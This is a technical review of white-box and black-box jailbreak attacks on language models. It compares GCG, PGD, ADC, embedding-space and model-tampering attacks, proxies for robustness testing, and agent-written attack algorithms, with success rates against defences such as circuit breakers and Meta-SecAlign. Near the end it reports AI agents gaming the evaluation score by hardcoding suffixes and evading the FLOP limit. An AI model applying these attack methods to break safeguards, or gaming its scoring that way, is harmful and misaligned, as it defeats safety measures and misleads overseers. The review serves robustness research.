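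The comparison differs from Geisler and colleagues' experiment in three ways. It measures loss on random strings, whereas they attacked harmful requests with agreeable targets. It removes PGD's extra weighting of the target's first token, which matters more for jailbreaks than for random text. It also counts FLOPs, whereas the original claim was about time. On the original hardware, though, PGD ran 94 times as many steps per second as GCG, compared with the 65 times expected from the FLOP count for that experiment's smaller GCG batch. More efficient use of the GPU therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.5, well short of ten.

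ADC's average loss hides large differences between models. It had the lowest loss of the five methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but did worse than GCG on Qwen and Llama-2. Its settings also transfer poorly between models. When *Claudini* tuned each method automatically on Qwen, GCG's mean loss across the five models fell from 4.43 to 3.26, while ADC's rose from 4.47 to 6.03 because the new settings helped on Qwen but hurt on the other four models. An evaluator who uses ADC on a new model may therefore have to tune it again, and the published compute figures don't include that tuning. ADC can be improved considerably with enough tuning, since the agents' best methods for random targets build on it.

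## Can attacks on embeddings, activations or weights stand in for attacks on text?

Continuous relaxations lose much of their advantage over GCG when their results are converted back to real tokens. An evaluator who doesn't need real tokens can attack the model's embeddings, activations or weights directly, often in seconds. Users of a hosted model can't enter the result as text, so the attack is useful for testing such a model only if its success helps predict the success of text attacks. Fast attacks of this kind help to rank models by robustness, although sending the harmful request unmodified ranks them at least as well. They estimate much less reliably how often text attacks will succeed on a particular model.

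### What each attack changes

An embedding-space attack changes the vectors that the model receives in place of tokens. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, add n free vectors z₁ to z_n after the embeddings e(x) of a request x, and look for the vectors that solve

min − log p( target | e(x), z₁, …, z_n ), over all real values of z₁, …, z_n

This is the same token-forcing loss that GCG minimises, but GCG also requires every zᵢ to be the embedding of some token. Without that requirement, each gradient step can move all the vectors at once, and the search needs no shortlist, candidates or rounding. A universal version optimises one set of vectors to minimise the average loss over N requests.

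Individual attacks needed only nine steps on average to make a model begin with the agreeable target. Nine forward and backward passes take as much compute as 27 forward passes, compared with 257,500 for a standard GCG run, which fits the paper's claim of a saving of four orders of magnitude. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on 68.5% of requests when Schwinn and colleagues counted only the answer at the first agreeable opening, and on 100% when they counted any answer along the way. (They used the refusal-phrase rule.)

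Other attacks change the model's hidden states or weights instead of its input. A latent attack adds vectors to the hidden states at a middle layer. Activation steering is a simple version that shifts the hidden states in a fixed direction. Fine-tuning attacks take a few gradient steps on the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls all of these model tampering attacks.

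In their experiments, an embedding or latent attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes, and fine-tuning took between 1 and 16 of each. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, the embedding attack took the equivalent of 1,800 forward passes. This is far fewer than the 5,120 to 25,600 taken by GCG, a gradient-guided text attack, but close to the 1,920 taken by the black-box attack PAIR and more than the 630 taken by the grey-box attack BEAST. The counts understate the compute used by fine-tuning, since each of its passes covers a whole batch of texts.

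### The argument for a margin of safety

Che and colleagues test language models against stronger attacks than they expect the models to face, much as engineers design a building to carry several times its expected load. This approach is also known as generalised adversarial testing. Text attacks find only some of a model's failures, and new text attacks will appear after the evaluation. If a model withstands an attacker who can alter its internals, it will probably also withstand one who can only send text.

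The vectors available to an embedding-space attack include the embeddings of real tokens. So, as with mixtures of tokens, the lowest loss over all vectors can't be higher than the lowest loss over all suffixes of the same length. If an evaluator could prove that no n vectors produce the target, no n-token suffix in the same place could produce it either.

When gradient descent fails to find an embedding-space attack, this doesn't prove that none exists. The attack may just be badly tuned, as with text. For example, the original evaluation of the circuit-breaker defence reported that embedding-space attacks succeeded on 15.7% and 9.6% of requests against two protected models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised both figures to 100% with three simple changes, which included a better choice of optimiser and drawing several answers per attack.

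The logical argument that embedding attacks bound the success of text attacks also depends on which vectors the attack may use. Schwinn and colleagues don't limit the size of the vectors. Many other embedding-space attacks stay close to the embeddings of the original request, which rules out thoroughly reworded requests. No such argument exists for hidden states or weights. A prompt doesn't alter the weights, so whether fine-tuning attacks bound the success of text attacks is an empirical question.

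### States that no text can produce

The main objection is that tampering with a model's internals may have effects that no prompt could. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost surely pushes a model into internal states that no prompt produces. The intuition is that prompts form a discrete list while hidden states vary continuously, so a state picked without regard to prompts will almost certainly differ from every state a prompt can produce. If so, a successful steering attack is not evidence that any prompt would have the same effect.

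On its own, this result is weaker than it sounds, because a steered state could be very close to one that text can reach and lead to exactly the same answer. An attacker also needs only a harmful answer, not a particular internal state. The paper leaves the question of closeness to future work. Its theorem doesn't cover quantised models, which store their numbers at low precision, though an experiment on one such model agreed with it.

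Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that free vectors can do things text can't. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, they optimised a single vector to make a model output a random string of 150 characters, and succeeded on all five strings they tried. With ten vectors they reached 400 characters. Each character came from a set of 94, so there are about 10²⁹⁶ possible 150-character strings. If the model always picks its most likely token, one real token from Llama-2's vocabulary can lead to at most 32,000 different outputs. A prompt would need at least 66 tokens for there to be as many possible prompts as strings.

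The same power makes these attacks a poor test of what a model knows. Chen and colleagues studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. Using facts about invented writers, they counted how many vectors it took to extract each fact from Llama-2. The average was 2.95 for a model that had learned the facts, 3.06 to 3.40 for models that had unlearned them, and 3.07 for a model that had never seen them. The differences were not statistically significant, so the attack itself was supplying the answers.

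This problem affects jailbreak evaluations less because their target is usually only an agreeable opening, and the model has to produce the rest of the answer. Schwinn and colleagues used such targets on a version of Llama-2 that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The model answered 3.6% of their questions correctly without an attack and up to 30.9% with one, close to the ordinary model's 34.5%. Using more vectors lowered the success rate, probably because the attack overfitted the opening. Sampling 100 answers per question without an attack recovered correct answers to 27.8% of the questions, so repeated sampling was enough to extract most of this knowledge.

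### Open-weight models

These objections apply to models that users can reach only by exchanging text through an application programming interface (API). Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change its embeddings, hidden states and weights directly, so a successful tampering attack on an open-weight model is a failure under realistic conditions and needs no text equivalent to count. The same is true of models whose weights leak, and partly true of hosted models that customers may fine-tune. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release nevertheless didn't include tampering attacks.

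The difference can be very large. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, then attacked the resulting models. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
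| Representation Rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting appears to resist text attacks very well, but tampering recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood tampering, and the model it produced struggled to write fluent text. The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish the weights. For a model behind an API, the middle column gives only a lower bound, because better text attacks may exist, and how far the true figure lies above it is unknown.

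### Fast proxies

An evaluator of an API model may settle for a test that takes less compute if its results correlate with those of a more demanding one. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for such a test on 33 open-weight models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen and Phi-3 families. They included ordinary chat models, models with extra safety training, and checkpoints that Beyer and colleagues trained themselves.

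Their expensive test was a simulated red-teamer that combined six attacks:

| Attack | Prompts tried per request |
|---|---|
| GCG | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | 200 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 112 |
| AutoDAN | 100 |
| BEAST | 40 |
| PAIR | 25 |
| Total | 727 |

They ran it on 300 AdvBench requests, for a total of more than 7 million attempts across all the models. The red-teamer succeeded on a request if at least one of the 727 answers was harmful according to two separate judges. This attacker is far stronger than standard GCG.

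They compared it with three proxies: an embedding-space attack, prefilling and direct prompting. In prefilling, the evaluator writes an agreeable opening to the model's answer and lets the model continue. In direct prompting, the evaluator sends the plain request once.

| | Seconds per request (H100 GPU) | Time for 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated red-teamer | 1,731 | 144 hours |
| Embedding-space attack | about 5 | 25 minutes |
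| Prefilling | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Direct prompting | 1 | 5 minutes |

The paper claims a saving of three orders of magnitude, which is right for prefilling and direct prompting, but the saving for the embedding-space attack is a factor of about 350.

In the workshop version of the paper, Beyer and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the red-teamer's success rates. Another version gives 0.87 and 0.94. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. Both equal 1 when the match is perfect.

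The two headline figures come from different proxies. In the comparison across model families, direct prompting, a black-box test that involves no attack, ranked models best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two proxies. But direct prompting fitted a straight line poorly, and the embedding-space attack and prefilling fitted one better.

Direct prompting needs many requests because its success rate was generally below 5%, except on models that the red-teamer broke almost every time. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests, a sample of 20 requests will contain no failures about two-thirds of the time, and the model will look the same as one that never fails. With 300 requests, the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding-space attack ranked models better when there were fewer than 50 requests, and direct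 prompting ranked them better when there were more. As models improve, direct prompting will need larger samples.

### Ranking models and estimating risk

A high rank correlation is useful to a developer who has 20 training checkpoints and can fully red-team only two. But it doesn't measure how often attacks will succeed. If the proxy's success rate were always a twentieth of the red-teamer's, the Spearman correlation would be 1, yet the proxy would underestimate the red-teamer's success rate by a factor of 20.

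An evaluator can estimate the red-teamer's success rate from a proxy score by fitting a line to models that have been through both tests. With a Pearson correlation of 0.86, the line accounts for 74% of the variance in success rates between models, and its typical error is about half their standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 30 percentage points (an invented figure), the estimate for one model would typically be off by about 15 points, which could change whether the model is judged acceptable.

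The estimate may also be less accurate for the models that matter most. The sample ranged from models with almost no protection to models with several specialised defences, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among models of similar robustness. Many of the 33 models are also variants of the same few base models. Even a perfect prediction of the red-teamer's results would cover only six known attacks.

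An embedding-space attack can be too strong to serve as a proxy. The improved attack from *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* also succeeded on every request against Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral, so it can't be used to rank those models by robustness. A proxy has to be tuned so that it sometimes fails, and the best setting for today's models may not suit later ones.

### Training against the proxy

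An attack can become a poor proxy for text attacks once developers train models to resist it. Developers have good reason to train against embedding-space attacks because doing so is cheap. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training Zephyr-7B against GCG, a text attack, cost $192, while continuous adversarial training (CAT), which uses embedding-space attacks, cost $20.

The robustness gained this way carries over to some text attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) introduced CAT and reports substantial gains against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on models from five families. *MixAT* found much less protection against attacks that reword the request. It tested models on 40 HarmBench behaviours. The last column counts a behaviour if the plain request or any of six attacks succeeded on it.

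| Llama-3-8B | Direct prompting | GCG | PAIR | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 0% | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

MixAT trains the model on embedding-space attacks around reworded requests as well as plain ones. CAT eliminated failures on plain requests and cut GCG's success rate by a factor of six, but did not reduce PAIR's. Direct prompting never succeeds against the CAT or MixAT model, but an attacker with several methods breaks the CAT model more than three times as often as the MixAT model. On Qwen2.5-32B, both kinds of training again brought direct prompting's success rate to 0%, while the rates in the last column were 82.5% for CAT and 7.5% for MixAT.

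With 40 behaviours, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so a larger sample might reveal a difference between the two models. The comparison also omits embedding-space attacks, but CAT trains against them, so a CAT model would probably resist them even if it is vulnerable to rewording.

Beyer and colleagues, however, found some evidence that the proxies may remain useful under ordinary use of CAT. Their 33 models included several trained with it. They also followed one CAT run on Llama-3-8B, and all three proxies closely tracked the red-teamer's results, although they compared only four checkpoints. Neither study tested the harder case, in which a developer picks training methods and checkpoints for their proxy scores.

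### Do tampering attacks predict or bound unseen text attacks?

Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B: eight checkpoints from each of the eight unlearning methods, plus one public model. They ran five text attacks on each version: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and a handwritten prompt. They also ran six tampering attacks: an embedding attack, a latent attack, pruning (which removes the least important weights), and three kinds of fine-tuning, one of them on harmless text. An attack succeeded if it raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The unlearning methods did not involve training against the text attacks, so these attacks served as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Every attack had to work on many questions at once so that it couldn't succeed by simply forcing one answer, the flaw that Chen and colleagues exposed.

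Fine-tuning worked well as a bound on text attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a proprietary text attack, which the UK AI Security Institute contributed later and most of the team could not access, on 60 of the 65.

Three things weaken this result. First, all the models descend from one base model, and checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so there are far fewer than 65 independent cases. Second, GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, at most a tenth of the original number, and a stronger search might have exceeded the bound more often. Third, the bound is loose. On the Representation Rerouting model in the earlier table, fine-tuning reached 66% while the best text attack reached 28%. Four of the five models with the highest unlearning scores ended up between 57% and 66% after tampering,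 so the bound is little help in judging which of them would be safest behind an API.

(The unlearning score is high when a model loses the hazardous knowledge but keeps its general ability.)

The milder attacks predicted the success of text attacks better than harmful fine-tuning did. The success of embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text correlated positively with that of the text attacks. Correlations with the Institute's attack were weaker, and only pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still clearly predicted its success.

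An evaluator who already runs text attacks gains a little from adding tampering attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the worst that any text attack would do to a model. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when the set could include tampering. Tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average text attack. The results of different text attacks correlate strongly with each other (between 0.78 and 0.97), so one text attack already predicts another of the same general kind well. A new kind of text attack might resemble the old ones less, in which case tampering could help more than this experiment suggests.

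Evidence on jailbreaks is more limited. On nine versions of Llama-3-8B, most of them with extra refusal training, fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks in eight cases. The exception was a model its developer had trained to comply with everything. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and these text attacks, which is unsurprising with only nine models. They also tested Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success but generally didn't exceed it, so the upper bound that held for single-prompt attacks failed for this stronger text attack.

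## Which white-box method is strongest at equal compute?

No white-box method is strongest on every model. The broadest comparison at equal compute is *Claudini*. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave 33 published attacks the same number of FLOPs, then had AI coding agents write new ones. Plain GCG with well-chosen settings matched the best of its successors at their default settings. The agents' attacks reached a lower average loss than any published attack, but on Llama-2 they did no better than GCG.

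### Why published speed-ups don't multiply

Zhao and colleagues made GCG up to 5.6 times faster, Geisler and colleagues claim a factor of ten for PGD, and Beyer and colleagues cut compute by a factor of 137.5 by searching less and sampling more. These gains probably don't multiply. If they did, combining all three would cut compute by a factor of 7,700 and reduce a standard GCG run to about 33 forward passes, far fewer than the 515 that a single GCG step takes.

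The gains from the three methods overlap because all three avoid scoring candidates. Probe sampling works by filtering candidates, so it can't speed up PGD, which has none to filter, and it helps little when an attacker mostly samples answers and does little searching.

The papers also use their own versions of GCG as baselines. Li, Guo and colleagues cut GCG's running time from 85 minutes to 3 by shrinking the batch alone, so a method that is faster than GCG with the large batch may not be faster than GCG with the small one. Suffix length also affects the comparison, because a longer suffix allows more solutions. Giving each method the same number of steps doesn't equalize compute, because some methods use more compute per step. When Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B, an AutoDAN step took almost five times as much compute as a GCG step.

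Even when two papers test the same attack, their implementations and evaluations may differ. *AdversariaLLM* describes implementations that contain bugs, use non-standard parts of the behaviour sets or come with no explanation of how success was judged. *SoK* adds that an attack's success rate also depends on how the target samples its answers and how many queries the attacker may send.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) recommends fixing either the budget or the success rate before comparing attacks. Otherwise, the comparison often means little unless one attack is better on every measure. The ranking can still depend on which budget is fixed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), two black-box attacks swapped ranks when their budgets changed, which is a reason to report results at several budgets.

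### A task that isolates the optimiser

In the main comparison, PGD and ADC roughly matched GCG when given 10¹⁷ FLOPs to make the model output ten random tokens. The prompt contained only a 15-token suffix.

A random string has no meaning to exploit. An attack can't profit from a well-chosen agreeable opening or from a gap in the safety training, so a low loss has to come from the search itself. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that the task is feasible, because a suffix longer than the target has room for an instruction to repeat it. (Only one agent, running GPT-5.5, found this trick.)

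To test all the attacks on equal terms, the comparison left out the parts designed for jailbreaks, such as rewards from a judge, penalties on refusals and extra weight on the target's first token. An attack that depends on those parts may rank low here and still be good at jailbreaking. For instance, REINFORCE-GCG normally uses a judge's verdicts on sampled answers to guide its search, and it ranked near last without them.

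### Default settings and tuned settings

Panfilov and colleagues then tuned the 25 best attacks with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, using 100 trials per attack on Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested the 12 most successful tuned versions on new targets and on five models. The table gives the mean loss for some of these attacks. A lower loss is better.

| Attack | Default settings | Tuned settings |
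|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues, both gradient corrections | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Li, Guo and colleagues, first correction only | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| Merging of several swaps, from I-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

The losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, GCG's loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each target token, and a loss of 2.51 to about 8%. Even the best published attack therefore usually fell well short of forcing the model to produce all ten tokens.

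Once tuned, GCG matched the two best attacks at their default settings. The gap between 3.23 and 3.26 is negligible because losses on a single model typically varied by one or two points from target to target. A method that beats default GCG by a point on this task may therefore have better settings rather than a better algorithm. But the two gradient corrections, also tuned, still beat tuned GCG by 0.75.

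Tuning can also make a method worse, as it did for ADC. Optuna kept finding settings that lowered the loss on the targets used for tuning, but the loss on new targets stopped improving. TAO-Attack also got slightly worse overall after tuning.

Some methods published as improvements on GCG did worse than GCG in this test. Faster-GCG, which reportedly beats GCG with a tenth of the compute, had a mean loss of 10.8, worse than even AutoPrompt's 9.2. The second gradient correction raised GCG's success rate by 21 points in the original small-batch experiment, but on its own it did worse here than plain GCG (4.92). These results don't disprove the original claims, because the targets, budgets and code all differ, but they do show that an advantage on one task may not carry over to another.

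### Agents that break defences

Researchers had already used AI agents to design attacks on image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break 75 defences against adversarial images. The code for 51 came from research projects, and the other 24 came from a course that presents known defences in a clean, simple form. A defence counted as broken if the agent cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

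The best agent on the course exercises broke 18 of the 24 (75%), while the best on the research code broke 11 of the 51 (21%). To find out where the second agent got stuck, Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps:

1. Run the defended classifier on an image. The agent managed this for 31 defences.
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that it has a gradient. This worked for 22.
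3. Take one step along the gradient and check that it does damage. This worked for 13.
4. Extend the single step to a full PGD attack. This worked for 11.

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had a gradient to follow. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. The agents ran on models from early 2025 or before, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the success rates are out of date. The distinction between handling messy code and designing an attack is still useful.

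### Agents that write attack algorithms

Panfilov and colleagues gave each agent working implementations of the 33 attacks, their results, and a script that scored any new attack under a fixed FLOP budget. The agent then repeatedly read the results, wrote a new attack, tested it on a GPU, and used the score to decide what to try next. It wrote only the algorithms that search for suffixes, never the suffixes themselves.

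In the main run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments on five random targets. It started on Qwen-2.5-7B, and when progress stalled, the researchers moved it to Llama-2-7B and later to Gemma-7B. They then tested its attacks on new targets and on two models it had not used, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each agent-written attack in the table is labeled with its experiment number.

| Mean loss | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | All five |
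|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Both corrections, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent-written, no. 15 | 0.63 | 4.39 | 3.11 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.88 |
| Agent-written, no. 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Agent-written, no. 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's attacks have the best averages by a clear margin, mostly because of their results on Qwen and Llama-3. On Llama-2, tuned GCG had the lowest loss of any published attack and beat all three of the agent's, even though the agent had run 44 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC with its default settings did even better, at 0.27. For a new model, an evaluator would do better to run several of these attacks than to rely on the average.

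Optuna tuned on Qwen alone while the agent worked on three models, but this difference has little effect on the comparison. The agent had also seen only Qwen when it wrote attack no. 15, which already averaged 1.88. The next 85 experiments improved the average by only 0.03.

Most of the gain came from combining existing techniques. The sixth attack combined ADC with the first gradient correction of Li, Guo and colleagues, and it already beat every Optuna result on the training targets. An agent using a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination. Panfilov and colleagues found few new ideas in the agents' work, and these were mainly ways to escape when the search gets stuck. They suspect the agents produced so few partly because the set-up only let them test complete attacks.

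Both agents reached a much lower loss when given the library of 33 published attacks. The Opus agent reached 0.12 on its training targets with the library and 2.12 when it started from GCG alone, even though it found probe sampling on the internet. The GPT-5.5 agent reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. In the run without the library, it mostly just adjusted GCG's settings.

### Results on two defended models

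An optimiser that does better on random strings is useful to an evaluator only if it also finds real failures. Panfilov and colleagues tested this on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. In each of 50 test cases, they spent 10¹⁸ FLOPs trying to make the model output a fixed, harmless word. The best published attack, after tuning, succeeded on 82% of cases and the best agent-written attack on 100%. The agent had developed its attack on random strings, using other models, so the attack can't have exploited a quirk of Meta-SecAlign. However, the searches skipped the retokenization check, so some of the successful attack strings may be impossible to enter as text.

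The second target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The agents worked directly on this model using one harmful query, and the researchers tested the results on 40 others.

| Attack on the safeguard | Loss, 40 queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| MAC | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO-Attack | 1.23 | 30% |
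| Agent-written, first run | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent-written, second run | 0.23 | 80% |

A lower token-forcing loss goes with a higher success rate throughout, which suggests that the loss was a good guide on this target. But the new algorithms probably add less than the gap between 47.5% and 80%, because the agents could tune their attacks on the safeguard, while the published attacks seem not to have been tuned for it.

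Selection inflates the agents' figures as well. For each run, Panfilov and colleagues reported the attack with the highest success rate on the same 40 queries. Suppose that 20 of a run's attacks were equally good, each with a true rate of 67%. If their results varied independently, the luckiest would score about 80%. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the attacks faced the same queries, and the published figure is also the best of many. Luck is therefore unlikely to account for a gap of over 30 points, particularly as a second run got a similar result with a very different algorithm. (An appendix gives the first run's attack 40% instead of 75%, perhaps a leftover from an earlier version of the experiment.)

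The agents also gamed the score. In the first run, one agent tried many random starting suffixes and wrote the best one into its code, which cut the training loss from about 1.2 to 0.6. Later it started each attack from the previous attack's final suffix, which got around the FLOP limit and cut the loss to 0.03. Variants of these two tricks make up about half of that run's 189 attacks. The researchers left these variants out of the results.

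*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), an Anthropic experiment with agents that do alignment research, ran into the same problem. Limiting how often the agents could submit work for scoring suppressed cheating only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still cheated. Someone therefore has to read the code that an agent produces, and FLOP counts don't include that work.

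### Should every defence have to survive such a search?

Panfilov and colleagues argue that this kind of automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence. Security researchers already expect defenders to face attacks tailored to their defence, and an agent can tailor those attacks without weeks of expert work.

A well-equipped laboratory could supply the compute. If each of the 100 experiments spent 10¹⁷ FLOPs on each of five targets, the main run used 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about as much as 140 standard GCG runs. At 1.8 hours per GCG run, that is about two days on the five A100 GPUs that each search used. The agents ran on subscriptions costing between $20 and $200. Larger models would require more compute, as would repeating the search for every defence in a paper.

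The need for gradients is a bigger obstacle. An outside evaluator can't run the search on a model whose weights are secret. If a defence includes a non-differentiable step, such as a filter that rewrites the prompt, the evaluator first has to build a differentiable substitute for that step, which the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* often failed to do.

A minimum test should also be the same for everyone, but this one depends on the agent and what it starts with. A defence that survives the GPT-5.5 agent may fail against the Opus agent. If the search breaks a defence, the result stands whichever agent found it, but a claim that a defence survived means little unless the researchers name the agent, its library and its budget.

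A stronger token-forcing attack also doesn't test robustness to other kinds of attack. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* cites a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG. The model also resists AutoDAN, which aims at the same target strings, fairly well, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which rewords the request. A defence could withstand every optimiser in *Claudini* and still be vulnerable to rewording.

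Panfilov and colleagues make the more modest demand that people who publish new attacks tune the older attacks before comparing against them. Tuning plain GCG took 100 automated trials and no agent.

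## Do white-box attacks find more failures than black-box red-teaming for the same cost?

At least one white-box attack, GCG, does not find more failures than black-box red-teaming for the same compute. In the main comparisons since 2024, an attack that needs no gradients from the target model has found at least as many failures as GCG, usually with less compute. But all of these comparisons have flaws, and white-box access still exposes some failures that black-box attacks miss.

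### The black-box families

Several kinds of attack need only the model's answers. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request, but it explores several rewrites in parallel and drops the weak ones. Best-of-N randomly changes the spelling of a request and sends hundreds of versions. Template attacks put the request inside fixed, prewritten text. Trained attackers are models that have learned from earlier successes which prompts work. Human testers devise prompts by hand. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) note in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that human testers have missed many unnatural-looking prompts that automated attacks find. The comparisons below exclude human testers, whose time can't be measured in FLOPs.

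In HarmBench, an early large comparison from 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found no attack that worked well against every model. Boreiko and colleagues consider HarmBench the most comprehensive benchmark in its coverage of models and attacks, but they object that such benchmarks ignore large differences between attacks. A table of success rates can therefore list an attack that uses little compute next to one that uses much more, without adjusting for the difference.

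### Risk as a function of compute

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues let GCG, PAIR and a set of eight templates make up to ten attempts at each behaviour, stopping at the first success. For each limit λ on the number of attempts, they calculate two quantities:

R(λ) = share of behaviours on which the attack succeeds within λ attempts

C(λ) = average FLOPs spent per behaviour within λ attempts

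Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. The compute to 50% risk is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches 50%. Suppose each attempt uses 10 TFLOPs (1 TFLOP is 10¹² FLOPs) and an attack is run on four behaviours. It succeeds on the first at attempt 1, the second at attempt 3 and the third at attempt 5, and never succeeds on the fourth. By attempt 3, it has succeeded on half of the behaviours, using 10 TFLOPs on one and 30 on each of the other three. The compute to 50% risk is therefore the average, 25 TFLOPs per behaviour.

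| Compute to 50% risk on HarmBench, TFLOPs | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needs ten times as much compute as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates. It also finds fewer failures. Within ten attempts, it succeeds on 73% of behaviours, compared with 97% for PAIR and 94% for the templates.

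These figures show that GCG is a poor choice for someone with a tiny compute budget, but they reveal little about what it finds in normal use, over hundreds of steps. One step with 128 candidates takes about as much compute as 131 forward passes. On a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 tokens, that is 183 TFLOPs before generating the answer and judging it, so 400 TFLOPs is enough for only two or three steps. By then GCG has typically replaced two or three of its 20 placeholder tokens. A full run with the original settings takes 900 times that 400 TFLOPs. The attacks that succeed this early mostly involve requests that the model was close to answering anyway, and the first attempt changes the request little or not at all.

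Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that a larger model is much better protected against GCG than against templates. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for templates. Most of this difference probably comes from the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model whose compute they count as part of the attack. Generating ten answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model takes at most 3.2 TFLOPs, so more than half of the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for templates must be judging. Judging takes about the same compute whatever the target's size, so including it masks the 14-fold difference in the compute needed to run the two targets. If the attack needs at least as many tries on the larger model, the compute used by the target alone must have risen at least 14-fold for templates too.

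(The stated length of the judge's input would make a single call cost at least 29 TFLOPs, more than several of the totals in the table. The totals must rest on shorter inputs.)

Counting the judge among the resources an attack uses puts the black-box attacks at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they beat GCG. But the judge is given only the rewritten prompt, not the original request, which favours PAIR because it can succeed by drifting to a harmless question. In one of the paper's examples, a request about downloading pirated files became a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the ordinary answer as unsafe. GCG keeps the request and changes only the suffix, so it can't benefit this way.

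The most useful result for white-box testing comes from comparing Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version of the same model with extra safety training. Under PAIR, the success rate within ten attempts was 98% for the original model and 75% for SafeRL. Under templates it barely changed (86% to 83%), but under GCG it rose from 36% to 67%. The same reversal appeared on JailbreakBench, where GCG's rate rose from 28% to 63%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training covered harmful requests in natural language but not the odd strings that GCG produces. Alternatively, the judge may count SafeRL as answering nearly plain requests more often, since SafeRL also did worse than the original model in PAIR's first few attempts. Either way, an evaluator who ran only PAIR and templates would have missed the regression.

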